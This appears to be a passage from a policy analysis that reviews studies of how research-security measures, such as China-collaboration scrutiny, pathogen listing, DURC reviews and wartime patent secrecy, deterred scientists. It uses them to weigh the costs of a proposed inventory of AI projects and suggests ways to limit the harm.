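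In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013, and compared them with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. From 2019, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group's record would predict. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the comparison group. These departures were concentrated in engineering and computing and in the mathematical and physical sciences.

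The study counts grants that scientists received, so it can't show whether they applied less often or agencies turned them down more often. The pandemic may also have affected scientists with Chinese research partners differently. But before 2019, scientists in the two groups stopped publishing at nearly the same rate, so a long-standing difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the results.

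Scientists of Asian descent made up 56% of the group with Chinese partners and 64% of those in the group who stopped publishing, so they stopped at about 1.4 times the rate of the group's other scientists. The figures are approximate because software inferred descent from names.

### Leaving a listed field

Scientists can also stay in research but change topics. Li and colleagues found that scientists with Chinese partners switched topics more than the comparison group. Those who switched lost less funding on average, but switching did not protect junior scientists or those in the fields with the most departures, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware.

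Putting a subject on an official list can have a similar effect. Berger and colleagues report that many researchers closed their programmes on the SARS coronavirus when it was added to the list of regulated pathogens in 2012. Seven years later, a closely related virus caused the Covid-19 pandemic. Several universities hired few or no people to study listed pathogens, but continued to hire people who worked on tuberculosis, which requires high containment but was not on the list. This suggests that the listing, rather than the danger of the work, deterred the universities. The comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from stigma, because the listing also brought heavy security duties.

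Researchers may instead continue the work but describe it differently. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) examined how the wording of computer science titles and abstracts changed after 2018, comparing about 9,000 papers that had at least one author in China with a worldwide sample. "Malware" became 83% less common in the Chinese papers and 11% less common worldwide, while "agriculture" increased far more in the Chinese papers than elsewhere. Wagner sees this as a sign that researchers were choosing less sensitive language. If they were, an inventory that relies on keyword searches would miss more and more of their work.

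The evidence for this is weak. "Facial recognition" disappeared from the Chinese sample, but "face recognition", which means the same thing, declined by about 31% both there and worldwide. "Drone" became seven times as common in the Chinese papers, which is hard to explain if authors were avoiding military-sounding words. Some of the changes may reflect new research topics or chance in a small sample.

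### Lost collaborators

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) is the best before-and-after study of collaboration, and it covers the life sciences. It compared 35,140 US scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China to 78,086 whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. After NIH began asking universities in 2018 about researchers' undisclosed foreign support, the first group published 2.1% fewer biomedical papers than the comparison group's trend would predict. Citations to their papers fell by about 10%.

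Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, several of whom were less willing to start projects with people in China. The drop in citations may mean that the research was less important, but part of the drop could come from Chinese scientists who no longer cited their former partners. Covid-19 is another possible cause, but the decline began in 2019 and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money.

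Wagner's co-authorship data, however, suggest that security rules were not the main cause of the decline in foreign collaboration, because more sensitive fields had smaller declines. The share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell in every field after 2018, but by only 3 to 6 percentage points in fields such as computer science and engineering, compared with 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology and nursing. Wagner suggests that scientists kept their most valuable partnerships and let the others go.

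But these figures combine partners from all countries, so they would not change if a Chinese laboratory replaced an American partner with a German one. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) found that China's international collaborations dropped sharply in 2021, especially with the United States. The international share is also a poor measure of lost work because China's purely domestic output was growing quickly, which lowers the share even if nobody ends a partnership. Wagner also acknowledges that partnerships that never began do not appear in publication data.

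The effect on foreign collaboration in general looks small. The share of NIH-funded papers with co-authors abroad peaked at 34.1% in 2018 and was still 31.9% in 2023, according to *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health*. Most of the harm seems to have fallen on people with ties to one country.

### Delay and secrecy

Under the 2014 DURC policy, a project could wait up to five months for approval after a university committee identified it as DURC. Berger and colleagues note that even a few weeks can matter to someone facing a deadline for a degree, a grant or a permanent job.

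Some pathogen researchers are now waiting much longer. NIH has had their projects on hold since a pause in June 2025, according to Cobb (2026) in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. In late November 2026, about 17 months later, the researchers were still waiting for the agency's guidance. A delay that long could take up a large part of a doctoral student's time in their program.

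Secrecy orders are the most extreme form of delay. During the Second World War, the US patent office placed more than 11,000 patent applications under such orders and lifted nearly all of them at the end of 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) found that the firms with the highest share of secret applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among firms with fewer than 20 earlier patents and firms without wartime research contracts. Some of these firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets. Gross thinks they more likely cut back their research, because switching to trade secrets would be easier for large firms than for the firms where the effect was strongest.

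Secrecy also held back other inventors. An application filed in 1940 could remain secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Among firms without wartime contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive later citations than those filed in 1940, after Gross adjusted for field and filing year. But the orders achieved their purpose, since new technical terms from secret patents became noticeably more common in books only after the orders ended.

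### Who pays for compliance

COGR (2022) estimated the cost to universities of complying with rules for disclosing foreign ties and other funding. In its draft results, the average first-year cost was $100,200 at smaller institutions, with research budgets of $15 million to $99 million, and $416,400 at larger ones. At these averages, a university with a $15 million research budget would spend 0.67% of it on compliance, while one with a $1 billion budget would spend 0.04%. But only four smaller institutions responded, and COGR represents the universities that would like lighter rules.

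Wider research-security programmes, which also include training and cybersecurity, can cost an institution more than $250,000 a year, according to a later COGR survey. Most respondents were still waiting for federal guidance or had only just started, so this figure is largely a forecast. According to JD Supra's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline*, the requirement to have such a programme applies to institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money. This threshold exempts the smallest universities, but a university just above it has to set up much the same programme as one 20 times its size.

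Universities often have few people to do this work. The National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025) mentions that Northeastern University has the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees for research-security compliance. DURC compliance had no outside funding, and Berger and colleagues found that institutions that hired staff for the reviews paid them from overhead or research funds.

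A short inventory form would be much cheaper. If 20,000 AI projects each needed two hours a year to complete it, at $100 an hour, the total would be $4 million a year. Berger and colleagues recommend counting the time spent on every project under review, including those that turn out to be irrelevant. On that basis, if 200 projects are of real concern, the form costs $20,000 for each of them. Legal advice could easily cost more. If one team in ten were unsure whether the rules applied and paid a lawyer $5,000 to find out, that would add $10 million.

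### Applying the evidence to an inventory

The studies of the China Initiative and the NIH investigations are a poor guide to the effects of an inventory entry, since an entry carries no threat of prison and doesn't stop a paper from being published. They are more relevant to the attestation that accompanies the entry, because many of Xie and colleagues' respondents were afraid of making a mistake on a form.

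Gross provides a more direct test, using about 19,000 applications that wartime officials also reviewed but decided to leave open. Using patent citations, Gross found no sign that the review alone held back later, closely related inventions. This is encouraging, since most projects on an inventory would also be reviewed and then left unrestricted. But the patent office sent notices to applicants who received a secrecy order, and many of the others may never have known about the review, whereas an AI team would know because it would have filled in the inventory form.

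An inventory would probably be less of a burden than the pathogen laws, because it would not require guards or months of background checks. Judging by the old DURC reviews, which are a closer match, a university laboratory like project A's could manage an extra review fairly easily if its university already had a committee. Project B's firm has no such committee. It is also small and has no government customer, and wartime secrecy hurt firms of that kind most. Project C's student has invested little in the subject and could easily choose another, and the switch would probably not show up in any data.

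None of these studies separates AI from the rest of computing. AI researchers may be harder to deter than pathogen researchers, because many of them can work without special facilities. They may also be quicker to leave a university for a company, where they would not need to apply for federal grants. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of Australia's 2024 export amendments. Such a study would be useful because those rules are not part of a prosecution campaign.

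### Whether clear rules reduce fear

Supporters of an inventory can reply that people are most afraid of rules they can't predict. Universities' complaints partly support this. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended export restrictions to affiliates of certain listed foreign organisations, so universities had to investigate who owned their partners. The Association of American Universities and two other associations objected in a joint letter that the rule did not specify how much checking was enough. They predicted that universities would turn down legitimate partners to be safe. They asked for objective standards, a searchable record of past decisions, and protection from penalties for institutions that had checked in good faith.

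The letter is a lobbying document, and its predictions are not evidence that anyone dropped a partner. But Berger and colleagues describe a case where clarification helped. NIH and one university disagreed about which projects counted as DURC, and several rounds of discussion delayed the university's first reviews. Once they had settled the definition, they found it easier to agree on new proposals.

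Researchers do not necessarily object to regulation. Morse cites a survey in which 93.4% of investigators said that the listed pathogens should be regulated, though many of them still worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. The survey may overstate support if it left out scientists who had already abandoned the field.

In the SARS example, researchers knew exactly when their virus was added to the list, but many still closed their programmes because they didn't want the administrative work. Clear rules can save teams from paying lawyers or turning away harmless partners, but they won't help much if listing brings heavy duties.

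### Limiting the harm

The most important protection is probably that a listing has no automatic consequences. If officials wanted to refuse a grant or require a licence, they would have to make a separate decision and give reasons. Teams could also have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to correct mistakes without penalty. Lying would still be punishable, since otherwise the audits would do little to deter it.

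A project's work, not the nationality of its staff, should determine whether it is listed. Leaving nationality off the form would not be enough. In Jia and colleagues' sample, about 53% of scientists of Asian heritage had written a paper with someone in China, compared with 27% of the others. A rule that listed everyone with a co-author in China would therefore pick out scientists of Asian heritage at about twice the rate of their colleagues. Officials concerned about a rival's military need to know about a project's partners, but they could record them after the project has qualified on technical grounds.

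The form should be short and ask for facts the team already has. Filing it should not delay the research, so the team would notify the government instead of asking for permission. If officials wanted to examine a project more closely, they would have a deadline, such as 30 days, after which the team could assume they had no further questions. Officials would have to request an extension for each of the few difficult cases that needed longer.

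The office should also publish its error rates, including the share of entries removed on appeal and the share of closer examinations that found no concern. It should break these down by field and, where the numbers are large enough to protect privacy, by researchers' background. Without such figures, researchers will judge the system by its most alarming cases, as many did after Chen's arrest. High error rates might frighten people at first, but publishing them would give the office a reason to reduce them.

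A government could also measure the chilling effect of its own inventory, which the United States did not do for dual use research of concern (DURC). It could choose half of the relevant fields at random and introduce the inventory form in them a year before the others. If grant applications or new foreign partnerships fell only in the fields that started early, the form would be the likely cause. The government could also use a brief anonymous survey to ask researchers in both groups which projects they had decided not to start.
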